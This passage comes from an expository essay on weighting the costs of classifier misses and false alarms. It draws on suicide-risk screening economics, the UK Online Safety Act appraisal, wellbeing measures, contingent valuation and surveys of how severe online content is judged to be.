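They simulated a population of adults with a primary care doctor, divided it into 1,000 groups by true risk, and followed it year by year over a lifetime. About 175 people in 100,000 attempt suicide each year, and about 9% of attempts are fatal. When the predictor flags a patient, the doctor offers help at an extra appointment costing $76. They simulated two kinds of help separately: a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, and a course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Either one lowers the risk of an attempt for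 12 months. The programme counts as cost-effective if it costs the health system no more than $150,000 per QALY gained, the top of the range earlier writers had proposed for American health care.

The table gives the catch rate and precision needed when the predictor raises false alarms on 5% of the patients who would not attempt suicide.

| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per patient helped | $96 | $1,088 |
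| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Patients who accept | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Catch rate needed (95% interval) | 17.0% (7.4–37.3%) | 35.7% (23.1–60.3%) |
| Precision needed, for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed, for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

So phone calls are worth making even if about 125 of the patients flagged are false alarms for each one who would have attempted suicide. For CBT the limit is about 60. Including the appointment and the patients who decline, CBT costs about $1,050 for each person flagged and the calls cost about $170. CBT therefore costs about six times as much but prevents only about three times as many attempts, so it is worth offering only if each person flagged is about twice as likely to attempt suicide without help. This follows from the formula H/(H + B), with money as the harm of acting needlessly.

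If doctors used a predictor with a catch rate of 25% to offer CBT, suicide deaths would fall by 1.56 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 0.52 for the calls. Yet CBT would be over the limit, at $221,000 per QALY, while the calls would be under it, at $107,000. Unlike the chatbot example, this calculation compares a health gain with a cost in dollars, so the result depends heavily on the dollar value given to a QALY. If the limit were $50,000, even the calls would need a catch rate of 57% to meet it.

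Ross and colleagues compared these requirements with three published predictors, which caught 26%, 33% and 48% of cases at the same false-alarm rate. They concluded that any of the three might be good enough for the calls and some for CBT, but recommended pilot studies rather than wide adoption. Their main worry was that the evidence for both the calls and CBT comes mostly from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and that people identified by an algorithm may respond differently. If the calls work only half as well for them, the required precision doubles to 1.6%.

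### Harm to the people wrongly flagged

The simulation counts the cost of every flagged patient's appointment and treatment, and a second version adds the value of the patient's time. Neither version includes any loss of health or wellbeing from being flagged, so a patient who is frightened or ashamed to learn that a computer flagged her as a suicide risk is treated the same as one who is untroubled. Ross and colleagues mention possible harms such as stigma and possible benefits such as relief from depression, but left both out because nobody had measured either among ordinary primary care patients.

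A small amount of distress would change the result. At $150,000 per QALY, the $170 spent on each patient flagged for calls equals about 0.0011 QALYs, or ten hours of healthy life. A patient whose quality weight falls by 0.1 loses that much in just over four days. If being flagged has this effect on every patient, it doubles the cost of flagging them and roughly doubles the required precision, from 0.8% to 1.6%. CBT is less sensitive because it costs much more, so the same distress adds only about a sixth. Leaving distress out therefore understates costs by the largest proportion for cheap actions, such as a chatbot's automatic message, which is cheaper than any phone call.

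### The last person flagged

The required precision is an average over everybody flagged, so a classifier can meet it even when its threshold is much too low. In the simulation, treatment costs the same and reduces risk by the same proportion for everyone who accepts it, so 0.8% is also roughly the lowest individual risk at which the calls are worth making.

In the simulated population, the average risk among flagged patients can be far higher than the risk of the last patients added to the list. The 1% of patients at highest risk have a 15.4% chance of an attempt within a year, compared with 1.35% for the next 4% and 0.21% for the 5% after them. A perfect predictor that flagged the riskiest tenth would have a precision of about 2.2%, nearly three times what the calls require. But half of the people flagged would have a risk of 0.21%, about a quarter of the level that justifies a call. For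 CBT, which requires 1.7%, the same problem arises even if only the riskiest 5% are flagged. Their average risk is 4.2%, but four in five of them have a risk of 1.35%, which is below the requirement.

A chatbot company that reports only the overall precision of its crisis detector may be making the same mistake. To check whether its threshold is right, the company should look at the conversations that score just above it.

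### How Britain appraised the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 obliges platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful content. The British government was in effect asking whether platforms across the country should catch more of this content, so it had to value the harms. *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the impact assessment by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts a monetary value on seven of them: child sexual exploitation and abuse involving contact, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, cyberstalking, fraud through users' posts, and cyberbullying. Together they come to £254 billion over ten years.

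The department calculated that the Act would have to prevent 1.3% of this harm a year, within a range of 0.9% to 1.7%, to cover its costs of roughly £3 billion, most of which are for extra content moderation. A reduction of 3% would bring benefits worth 2.3 times the costs. The department didn't try to predict how much harm the Act would prevent.

DSIT describes this as a very conservative approach, because many online harms are missing from the total. Material that encourages suicide or eating disorders, for instance, is not among the seven. The costs are also incomplete, because the department discussed the effects on free expression and privacy without giving them a monetary value. It did estimate that the largest platforms would spend about £2.5 million over ten years writing the assessments they must publish of how their safety policies affect expression and privacy.

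The gap matters because DSIT expected lawful speech to disappear. The Act requires the largest platforms to give adults tools for managing certain kinds of legal content. DSIT thought companies would restrict or remove the content instead, since that is cheaper than building the tools, though it noted that many large platforms already ban such material. In the calculation, the only cost of wrongly removing a lawful post is the work of removing it. Nobody could set a threshold on that basis, because if a false alarm is counted as harmless, H is zero and the formula would lead to removing everything.

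The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the evidence behind British legislation, passed the assessment as fit for purpose but rated its cost-benefit analysis only "satisfactory". RPC's *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024) points out that the benefits come largely from reducing things that are already crimes, and asks for a better explanation of why existing law enforcement isn't enough. It also notes the department's admission that there is little evidence the benefits will reach the level required. The committee thought that dropping the duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults had greatly reduced the danger to speech. It still wanted more analysis of whether companies facing huge fines would remove too much, and suggested studying a similar German law, on which one report had been fairly reassuring.

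The committee also noticed that the break-even figure had fallen from 2.1% in an earlier version. The estimated total harm had almost doubled, from £135 billion, mainly because officials now believed that cyberstalking was much more common. More victims can justify spending more on the problem as a whole, but this is no reason to raise k, because each missed case is no worse than before.

### Brief distress

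Most false alarms, and many misses, cause distress that lasts minutes or days, but QALY methods were designed for longer-lasting states. In a time trade-off, people usually consider ten years in a state, and using their answers to weight an afternoon of distress assumes that the weight doesn't depend on how long the state lasts. Respondents might refuse to give up any life to avoid a minute of distress, which would give that distress no weight. EQ-5D covers how people feel on the day they fill it in, so it misses a fright that was over by the previous evening.

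Life satisfaction has a similar weakness. HM Treasury allows analysts to scale an effect down for periods shorter than a year, as in the chatbot example. But it warns that figures for one-off events are unlikely to be realistic, and it has little confidence in life-satisfaction estimates for small changes such as an extra cinema trip. A tenth of a point for a day is that sort of change. Calculating k involves dividing by this quantity, which is the smallest and least reliable one used, so halving it doubles k.

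MacLennan and Little (2024), who had both helped write the Treasury's guidance, studied this problem for Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, in *Evaluating the Wellbeing Impacts of the Online Safety Act*. They distinguish life satisfaction from momentary feelings, which researchers can record by prompting people on their phones. A single experience may change how someone feels for an hour without affecting their life satisfaction, though frequent experiences can add up. They consider life satisfaction the better measure for policies that work over years, but think momentary feelings are easier to link to a particular cause.

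An operator could measure both kinds of mistake by their effect on how users feel at the time. It could show the support message to a random half of the users whose scores are close to the threshold, then ask both halves a little later how they feel. If answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of two points, about 6,300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point. A service with a million conversations a day could find that many people. The harder problem is ethical, because some users who don't get the message may need it. MacLennan and Little think randomised trials of specific safety measures are feasible, but only with careful attention to the risk of exposing the comparison group to more harm. A scale of momentary feelings would also miss damage that appears later, such as a depression that deepens over months.

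Most of the data needed to replace the invented figures in the chatbot example don't exist yet. Ofcom's survey covers 43 kinds of harmful content and how much the latest experience bothered people, but not their life satisfaction. The big national surveys measure wellbeing well but include few questions about online harm. Most studies that connect the two measure people only once, so they can't show whether harmful content makes people unhappy or unhappy people come across more of it. MacLennan and Little recommend adding life-satisfaction questions to Ofcom's surveys, but they doubt this would reveal the effect of the Act, because online safety accounts for so little of the variation in people's wellbeing.

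### Adaptation and children

People get used to many changes, and their life satisfaction recovers. According to MacLennan and Little, this happens mainly when people can explain the change and it stops drawing their attention. Users may well adapt to the momentary shock of graphic images. They are less likely to adapt to cyberbullying, because victims can't understand why the bullies chose them and keep being reminded of the bullying. This prediction rests more on general theory than on studies of online bullying, but it gives operators a reason to assume that targeted harassment causes longer-lasting distress than gore, and so to assign it a higher k.

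Adaptation also raises a moral problem. Suppose a woman has received abuse every day for years and now barely reacts to it. Another abusive message would lower her satisfaction less than a newcomer's, so a filter designed to save the most WELLBYs would protect her less. An operator could avoid this by using the average effect on all targets, but would then be relying on a judgement about fairness that doesn't come from the wellbeing data.

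How children's distress can be measured depends on their age. *The C-WELLBY* (2025), which proposes a child's version of the WELLBY, draws on two surveys in which children gave stable and valid answers about life satisfaction from about age 10. Teenagers who use chatbots and social media are therefore generally old enough for the ordinary measure, but children under 10, who make up about 11% of the British population, are too young for it. Bahl explains that the proposal would estimate younger schoolchildren's life satisfaction from reported happiness or from assessments of behaviour, and would value a child's WELLBY the same as an adult's. For infants, health measures may be the only option.

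### Harms that leave the answers unchanged

Even a perfect survey would miss some harms. If a reviewer reads a woman's chat about her marriage and she never finds out, she loses no QALYs or WELLBYs. Anyone who thinks the reviewer wronged her has to count that wrong separately.

Counting only measured distress would also lead reviewers to read more private conversations. The operator would not count undiscovered intrusion against human review, so a wider range of scores would seem worth reviewing.

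## What would people pay to avoid these harms?

The woman whose chat a reviewer read in secret lost no wellbeing, but she might have paid to prevent the reading. Economists count similar preferences as "passive-use value", such as the value people place on keeping a remote coastline clean although they will never see it. A clean coastline has no market price, so researchers use contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay for it or accept as compensation for losing it. Researchers could also ask what people would pay to avoid a missed threat or a wrongly opened chat, or what they would accept as compensation for one.

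### How a survey produces a price

The researcher first describes a scenario, such as one in which a messaging service could lower its filter's threshold so that a typical user receives one threat a year instead of three. The researcher then specifies the payment vehicle, or how people would pay, such as through a higher subscription or a tax. Each respondent sees a single price, drawn at random from a short list, and answers yes or no to whether they would pay it.

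Suppose the prices are $1, $5, $10 and $20 a year, and the shares who agree are 50%, 35%, 25% and 15%. The median willingness to pay is $1, the price at which half say yes. To estimate the mean, the researcher works out how many people would stop at each price. Here, 15% would pay $1 but not $5, 10% would pay $5 but not $10, 10% would pay $10 but not $20, and 15% would pay at least $20. That gives an average of at least $4.65, or about $2.33 for each of the two threats avoided.

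The median shows what a majority would vote for, but an operator who wants to minimise total harm needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of users gives the total value. The mean depends heavily on the respondents willing to pay the most. Here, the 15% who agreed to the top price account for $3 of the $4.65 mean.

A choice experiment prices several features at once. Respondents choose repeatedly between two versions of the service, which differ in how many threats reach them, how many of their own harmless messages the filter blocks, and what they pay. In the usual statistical model, each version gets a score:

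score = −(a × threats) − (b × blocked messages) − (c × price),

and the chance that somebody picks the first version over the second is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. The researcher finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the choices people made. If a is 0.6, b is 0.03 and c is 0.2, avoiding a threat is worth a/c, or $3, and avoiding a blocked message is worth b/c, or 15 cents. The cost ratio k is a/b, or 20. Money cancels out, as the price of a WELLBY did, so a researcher who only wants k can leave the price out of the options altogether.

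Respondents in such an experiment weigh harms they imagine happening to themselves. Misuse that a detector misses may hurt people who have never used the service, and users may give those people very little weight in their choices.

### The oil spill dispute

Contingent valuation became publicly controversial because of the money at stake. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law that required new rules for assessing the damage from spills. A federal court had already accepted that damages could include passive-use value if someone could measure it reliably. Surveys often found that people would pay $20 to $50 on average to prevent a particular kind of damage, which comes to billions of dollars across 100 million American households. Exxon sponsored a symposium at which economists attacked the method.

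The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules, asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics for advice. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) set demanding standards. Researchers should draw a random sample of the population, keep refusals low, test the questionnaire carefully and preferably interview people face to face. They should tell respondents how common such accidents are and how much the country already spends on preventing them, then ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated sum, as in a referendum. The panel distrusted open questions such as "what is the most you would pay?", because respondents could name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it.

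The panel did not require a survey to meet every guideline in full, but it thought that even one serious departure would suggest unreliable results. A pop-up poll in a chat app, answered only by users who choose to respond, would depart from several. Surveys that follow the guidelines are expensive, and the panel expected them to be worthwhile only for major spills, but a service with a million conversations a day could probably justify one.

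### Exaggeration, scale and income

People say they would pay more than they actually do. The panel described an experiment about donations for two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. The researchers asked one group whether they would donate to keep the water flowing, and asked another group to donate on the spot. More people agreed when the donation was hypothetical, but those who agreed named similar amounts in both groups. Even for a familiar product like strawberries, a survey overestimated how much people would buy, sometimes by 50%.

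The Montana researchers hoped that analysts could simply discount the answers. Analysts may not need to do so for k, because exaggerating both harms by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. But the factor probably isn't the same, since most people know what it is like when a message fails to send and few have received a death threat.

Insensitivity to numbers is a more serious problem. In one study, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Critics concluded that respondents were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. Defenders answered that the questionnaire had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents could reasonably have treated both losses as small. Arrow and colleagues still thought the result raised serious questions about whether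 the answers were rational.

If users responded to threats in this way, a company that asked about preventing 200,000 of them would get a price per threat 100 times lower than one that asked about 2,000. If the price of a false alarm stayed the same, k might be 10 instead of 1,000, and the company in the million-conversation example would choose setting C instead of setting A. Asking about the two or three threats that one person might receive should help, because people can picture them. The researcher should also vary the number between respondents and check that the total they would pay changes with it. The panel rejected the cheaper check of asking each person about several numbers, because people might then give answers that look consistent but that they don't mean.

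How much people would pay also depends on their income. A student who can spare $2 and a lawyer who can spare $200 may dread the same threat equally. If the same users suffer both misses and false alarms, income affects both prices and largely cancels out of k. It doesn't cancel out when a filter's misses fall mostly on poor teenagers and its false alarms on well-paid professionals. In that case, an operator can use one average price for everybody, as HM Treasury does for a WELLBY.

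### Paying for Facebook and being paid to leave it

In standard economic theory, the most that people would pay for something should be close to the least they would accept to give it up. In many experiments, they demand about twice as much as they would pay. For social media the gap is far larger. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a 2018 pilot survey of 439 Facebook users, in which the median user would pay $1 a month to use the site but would demand $59 a month to stop. In a larger, nationally representative survey of Americans, the medians were $5 and $98.50. The gap was similarly wide for the other eight platforms in that survey, including YouTube, WhatsApp and LinkedIn.

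Some of this may be the ordinary tendency to value things more once we own them. People also think about what else their money could buy when asked to pay, and seem to think about it less when offered payment. But 46% of the pilot's respondents said they would pay nothing for a site they used every month. Sunstein suspects many were protesting against the idea of paying for something they had always had for free. In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), where he first published the surveys, he suggested the high demands for compensation might be protests too, in which case neither figure is a good measure of how Facebook affects people's lives.

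Other evidence also suggests that these prices don't always reflect wellbeing. Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those users became happier and less anxious than users who had stayed, yet they still wanted a median of $86 to stay away for another month, compared with $100 before the experiment. They may have missed political news or contact with friends, which matter to people without necessarily making them happier, or they may just have adjusted their first figure downwards.

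What people would pay also depends on what everybody else does. Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own, but would pay $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave it. Similarly, a user might refuse a personal filter because her friends will be discussing the posts it hides, but still want the platform to remove those posts for everyone. Researchers who survey users to set a platform's threshold should therefore ask about a change for all users.

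### What people pay to avoid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, came close to putting a market price on a filter. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension and randomly chose about half to have toxic posts hidden on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The extension hid anything its classifier scored above 0.3, a score meaning that about three in ten people would call the post toxic. This removed about 7% of what the treated group would have seen, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower than in the other group.

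Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to choose between keeping the extension for another month and receiving a sum of up to $6. Ten participants, picked at random, got what they had chosen, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. Among the 375 people who answered, the average amount they required to give up the extension was $4.80, and it was 12.5 cents higher in the group whose extension hid posts. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be between −44 and +69 cents, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

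Only that difference could measure the value of hiding toxic posts, because the other group's extension hid nothing. The participants also didn't know what they were pricing, because the researchers had told them only that the extension might improve their pages by changing the content. Withholding the details to avoid influencing their behaviour was sensible for an experiment on behaviour, but it conflicts with the NOAA panel's requirement that respondents understand what they are valuing.

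In a separate survey of 4,120 Americans, the same team measured how much more people wanted to be paid to read hateful posts. Each participant copied out two practice posts and then named a price for copying 100 more. One group's second practice post declared hatred of Black people, and another group's was identical except that it declared hatred of Mondays. The first group wanted 62 cents more, on top of about $13. If they expected half of the 100 posts to be hateful, like their practice posts, that is just over a cent per hateful post. When the researchers left out the participants in an earlier pilot, the difference shrank to 46 cents and was no longer statistically significant. Swearing made no difference to the price.

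These figures cover the annoyance of reading abuse aimed at somebody else, which is probably a small part of the harm. They also suggest that a filter based on these prices would give the least protection to the people whom hate speech most often targets. People outside ethnic and sexual minorities wanted $1.15 more for the abusive version than for the harmless one, while members of those minorities wanted no more. The contrast is statistically weak, but it resembles the problem of the woman who has got used to daily abuse.

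A platform also can't use clicks to work out how much people would pay to avoid hateful posts. Participants who saw the hateful post were 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments below it, although they wanted more money to read others like it.

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, tested whether users value moderation by measuring how much money they would accept to give up social media. He told some of 3,000 American Twitter users that the platform acted against 3.6% of hateful tweets, and others that it acted against 9.1%. Both figures were true, under different definitions of "hateful". He then offered them real money to stay off social media for a week. If users valued moderation, those who heard the higher figure should have demanded more to stay off. They demanded $33.60 on average, compared with $33.70 in the other group.

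This is weaker evidence against moderation than it sounds. Fewer than 1% of tweets were hateful, so the two groups' figures differed by fewer than six tweets in 10,000. So small a change is unlikely to have much effect on the value of a week of Facebook, YouTube and everything else. In another experiment, Jiménez-Durán reported half of a sample of 6,000 tweets, nearly all of which contained slurs about disability. Over the next three weeks, people who had received the reported tweets as replies spent about 10% more time on Twitter than people who had received the unreported ones. So moderation may matter a good deal to the targets of abuse and hardly at all to the average user. But more time on a site doesn't prove that somebody is better off, as the clicks on hateful posts showed.

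The newest experiment raises the possibility that people would pay for a filter that harms them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 664 people that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The treated group's symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts had no such effect. The filter seems to have made people lonelier by removing what their friends and political allies were arguing about. The harm was concentrated among heavy users of Facebook and X, and almost absent among heavy users of Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends. The team's earlier experiment found no clear effect on wellbeing.

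Treated participants were no more likely than others to say that their social media had changed, so they could hardly have said what they would pay to avoid the filter's effects. The researchers instead converted the symptoms into QALYs, valued these at each participant's own income, and arrived at a cost of about $158 per person. This method assigns a lower cost to the same symptoms when the participant is poorer.

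If we counted only these viewers, the benefit B of hiding a toxic post would be negative and a filter should never hide one. But the experiment did not measure any benefit to the people the posts attacked, and the researchers stress that online hate speech can lead to violence offline. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, and moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

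Comparable prices are hard to find for a chatbot's mistakes, such as a needless refusal or a reviewer reading a private chat. An operator who wanted them would have to decide which question to ask and then run the survey.

### Who already holds the right?

We can ask a user what she would pay for protection, which assumes she doesn't yet have it, or what she would accept for losing it, which assumes it is already hers. Arrow and colleagues recognised that the second question is the correct one for environmental damage that has already happened. They still preferred the first, because people exaggerate the compensation they would need and a payment question gives a lower, more cautious figure. A lower figure is cautious when a court is charging an oil company, but not when someone is setting a classifier threshold, because understating the harm from missed threats lets more of them through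 and understating the harm from false alarms blocks more harmless messages.

Suppose users of the chatbot service that interrupts some of them with a message about crisis support would pay $60 to get that message in a crisis and $1 to avoid a needless interruption. Suppose also that they would demand 20 times as much to go without the message or to accept the interruption, which is roughly the gap between what people would pay and what they would demand in the national Facebook survey.

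| What users are entitled to | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | k | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $60 | $1 | 60 | B |
| Freedom from interruption | $60 | $20 | 3 | C |
| Support in a crisis | $1,200 | $1 | 1,200 | A |
| Both | $1,200 | $20 | 60 | B |

The users have the same feelings in every row, but the threshold ranges from 25% when they are entitled only to be left alone to less than 0.1% when they are entitled only to support. Even with the ordinary twofold gap, k could be anywhere from 30 to 120, which is enough to change the best setting from B to A.

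Asking the same kind of question about both mistakes removes the problem if the gap between what people would pay and what they would demand is equally wide for each, but it may not be. People might demand about as much to give up a little convenience as they would pay to keep it, but demand far more to let a stranger read their messages than they would pay to prevent it.

For some harms it would also be wrong to treat the two sides alike. Nobody has a right to send death threats, and a survey that asks the target what she would pay to stop receiving them treats her safety as something she has to buy. She may well answer "nothing" because she thinks the sender or the platform should pay. The NOAA panel warned about this kind of answer, noting that some people would vote against a tax to prevent oil spills because they thought the oil industry should pay. If an analyst records the target's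 answer as zero, he will conclude that threats don't bother her. Discarding it as a protest leaves out the opinion of someone who believes she has a right not to be threatened. Researchers can avoid asking the victim to pay by asking what fine the wrongdoer deserves, and courts avoid it when they award compensation.

Asking people how much money they would accept doesn't give a usable average when some refuse every offer. Suppose 5% of users say that no sum would persuade them to let a reviewer read their chats. The mean is then infinite unless the researcher assigns them a maximum. A maximum of $1,000 adds $50 to the average cost of a wrongly opened chat and a maximum of $10,000 adds $500, so the researcher's choice could affect the threshold more than the other 95% of answers.

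## What do surveys of severity show, and can their ratings serve as weights?

Asking people what fine a wrongdoer deserves measures a harm without making the victim pay for protection. A simpler method is to ask people how bad each harm is. Researchers have tried both methods with online content. However, k is a ratio, and most rating scales don't measure ratios, so their ratings can't be used directly as weights for a classifier.

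### Ranks, ratings and ratios

People who rank a death threat as worse than an insult may think it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Statisticians call a ranking like this an ordinal scale. If false alarms are equally harmful in both cases, the ranking shows that the threshold should be lower for threats than for insults, but not how much lower.

A five-point rating has the same weakness. The step from "somewhat upsetting" to "very upsetting" may be much smaller than the step from "very upsetting" to "extremely upsetting". Researchers usually number the answers from 1 to 5 and average them, but they could just as well number them from 0 to 4. If one kind of post averages 4.68 and another 2.48, the first looks 1.9 times as bad. Numbered from 0 to 4, the same answers average 3.68 and 1.48, and the first looks 2.5 times as bad.

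Paired comparisons, like those behind the disability weights, give more information. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) uses an experiment in which people chose which of two posts moderators should deal with first. Such choices show how far apart two harms are in severity, but not how many times worse one is than the other. Similarly, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C doesn't mean "no heat". To support ratios, a severity scale needs a zero that means "no harm".

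Magnitude estimation is meant to measure ratios directly. Respondents can use any numbers they like, as long as something twice as bad gets a number twice as large. The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed the method in the mid-twentieth century to measure how loud sounds seem and how bright lights look.

### Fines for harmful posts

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) used an open-ended scale to measure the perceived severity of 66 kinds of content. With funding from Facebook, the researchers surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person read 33 scenarios, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. For each one, they said how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook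 should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. The severity score was the average of the two sums, after some rescaling. Respondents also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

In every country, scores on the open scale rose roughly exponentially from the mildest kind of content to the worst. On the curve fitted to the American answers, each step up the ranking added about 3%, so the severity score doubled every 24 places. The rise in the five-point ratings was closer to a straight line. Americans ranked child exploitation imagery as the most severe and "engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait, as the least. The first scored about 15 times as high as the second on the open scale, but only 1.9 times as high on the five-point scale.

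To turn these scores into thresholds, we need to know how bad a false alarm is, which the survey didn't cover. If wrongly removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a piece of clickbait, the threshold for child exploitation imagery is 1/(1 + k), where k is its score divided by the score for clickbait.

| Scale | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Five points, numbered 1 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| Five points, numbered 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
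| Open-ended sums of money | 14.8 | 0.06 |
| Rank, from 1 for the mildest to 66 for the worst | 66 | 0.015 |

With the five-point ratings, whether a platform removed an image with a 30% chance of showing a child being exploited would depend on how the answers were numbered. The open scale gives a more sensible result, but that result depends on how bad false alarms are assumed to be. If wrongly removing a post is five times as bad as clickbait, k falls to 3 and the threshold rises to 0.25.

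The figure of 15 also doesn't mean people thought one harm was 15 times as bad as the other. To compare answers in different currencies, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. Suppose one respondent would fine people $100 for clickbait and $200 for child exploitation imagery, and another would fine them $100 and $1 million. If these are their lowest and highest answers, both end up with scores of 0 and 550,000. The rescaling therefore discards what an operator most wants to know, which is how much worse each person thinks the worst harm is. The averages show only where each category falls within people's own ranges, about 47% of the way up for child exploitation imagery and 3% for clickbait. Dividing each person's answers by their highest, without first subtracting the lowest, would have kept the ratios. The researchers published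 the responses, so somebody could redo the calculation.

A fine reflects blame as well as harm. A teenager who posts a picture of her own self-injury may badly distress people who see it, but few of them would want to fine her. The question about how much Facebook should spend has less of this problem, and averaging the two answers hides the difference between them.

Willingness to fine can differ even between people who find a post equally bad. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed invented posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans in 2019. The two groups gave broadly similar ratings of hatefulness, but Germans chose a fine for 21% of the posts and Americans for only 9%. German law allows fines for some kinds of speech that American law protects, which may explain the gap. A classifier that used fines as weights would treat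 these posts as more harmful in Germany only because people there find fining more acceptable.

### Disagreement between countries

No two of the eight countries in Jiang and colleagues' survey ranked the 66 categories in the same order. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. For 18 categories, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart, half the list. The widest gap was 45 places, for both depictions of self-injury and content that sexualises minors. The typical category of violent content ranked 23rd in the United States and 46th in the Philippines. But respondents in all eight countries put clickbait last or second to last, and generally put harm to children and other vulnerable groups near the top.

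These gaps look larger as ranks than as differences in severity. The fitted curves rise by between 1.5% per place in India and 3.1% in Vietnam, so a gap of 45 places corresponds to a two- to fourfold difference in severity. In the chatbot example, setting B is best for any k between about 22 and 100, so two countries could disagree by that much and still choose the same setting. This is only a rough guide because the scores were rescaled.

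Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. Each category got only about 100 ratings per country, and neighbouring categories had very similar scores, so a few unusual answers could move a category many places in the ranking. This could help explain why the countries seemed to disagree most about categories in the middle of the list.

Even a reliable national average could be a poor guide to harm. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that Americans ranked depictions of eating disorders so low, and suggest that people who don't know the consequences of anorexia may just see someone thin. They warn platforms not to treat users' perceptions as the standard for policy, because a widely held value can still be wrong. Asking people who have suffered the harm may help, but it won't necessarily produce higher ratings. In Munzert and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had been targets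 of hate speech were no more likely than others to want sanctions.

### Can people think in ratios?

American juries face a similar task when they turn their anger at a company into a sum of money. *Assessing Punitive Damages* describes a study of 899 Texas voters, who each read ten short cases about injured customers. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and others rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The rest named a sum in dollars. The researchers drew answers at random to form imaginary juries of 12 and used the median answer as each jury's verdict. When they repeated this with new juries, the two sets of punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.89, but the dollar awards had a correlation of only 0.42.

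In *The outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein, who worked on this research with Daniel Kahneman, attributes the difference to "scaling without a modulus". The jurors had no agreed reference point, so two equally outraged jurors could choose $500,000 and $10 million. Giving everyone the same reference, such as by saying that an insult counts as 10, makes their answers much more alike.

A jury has to get the dollar amount right, but k stays the same if someone names sums ten times as high as everyone else's for both mistakes. Averaging over more people also helps. With imaginary juries of 30, the correlation between the two sets of dollar awards rose to 0.80.

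The study also suggests a way to combine the two kinds of scale. Punishment ratings from 12-person groups predicted the whole sample's typical dollar awards slightly better than 12-person dollar awards did. The researchers therefore considered asking juries only for a rating and converting it to dollars with a fixed formula. An operator could similarly convert five-point ratings of harm into weights. If each extra point multiplied the weight by 3.4, for example, the harms with American averages of 2.48 and 4.68 would again differ by a factor of about 15. The public's ratings would determine the order and spacing of the harms, but the operator would have to justify the choice of 3.4.

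A more basic problem is that people may not use numbers as multiples at all. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, asked 20 people to rate the brightness of grey rectangles against a reference with a value of 10. Brighter rectangles got higher numbers in one condition and lower numbers in the other. Someone who thinks in ratios would rate a rectangle that looks five times as bright as the reference 50 in the first condition and 2 in the second, with both answers meaning "five times". But when the scale was reversed, participants gave more extreme ratings to the brightest rectangles and less extreme ratings to the darkest. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche think that people judge differences instead. On their account, people spread their ratings below the reference across the ten units between it and zero, and then hesitate to go far enough above it.

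The same habit could bias k in either direction. If researchers give a false alarm the value 10 and ask respondents to rate a miss, respondents may choose too low a number, which makes k too small. If researchers give the miss the value 10 and ask about the false alarm, respondents may choose a number too close to zero, which makes k too large. Researchers could ask half the sample each way and treat the two results as a range.

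That range might be wide, judging by experiments on loudness. When a sound's physical intensity is multiplied by I, its perceived loudness is multiplied by about I^a. Mertens and colleagues cite estimates of a from 0.24 to 0.85. A sound with 100 times the intensity would therefore seem about 3 times as loud by the lowest estimate and 50 times as loud by the highest, even though everyone in those experiments could hear the sounds.

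*Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* (Ellermeier and Kattner, 2026) reviews direct tests of whether such numbers behave like multiples. Most people reach the same loudness whether they double a sound's loudness and then triple it, or triple it and then double it. This suggests that people have a consistent inner scale. But making a sound "six times as loud" in one step often gives a different result from doubling and then tripling it, so we can't take the number six literally.

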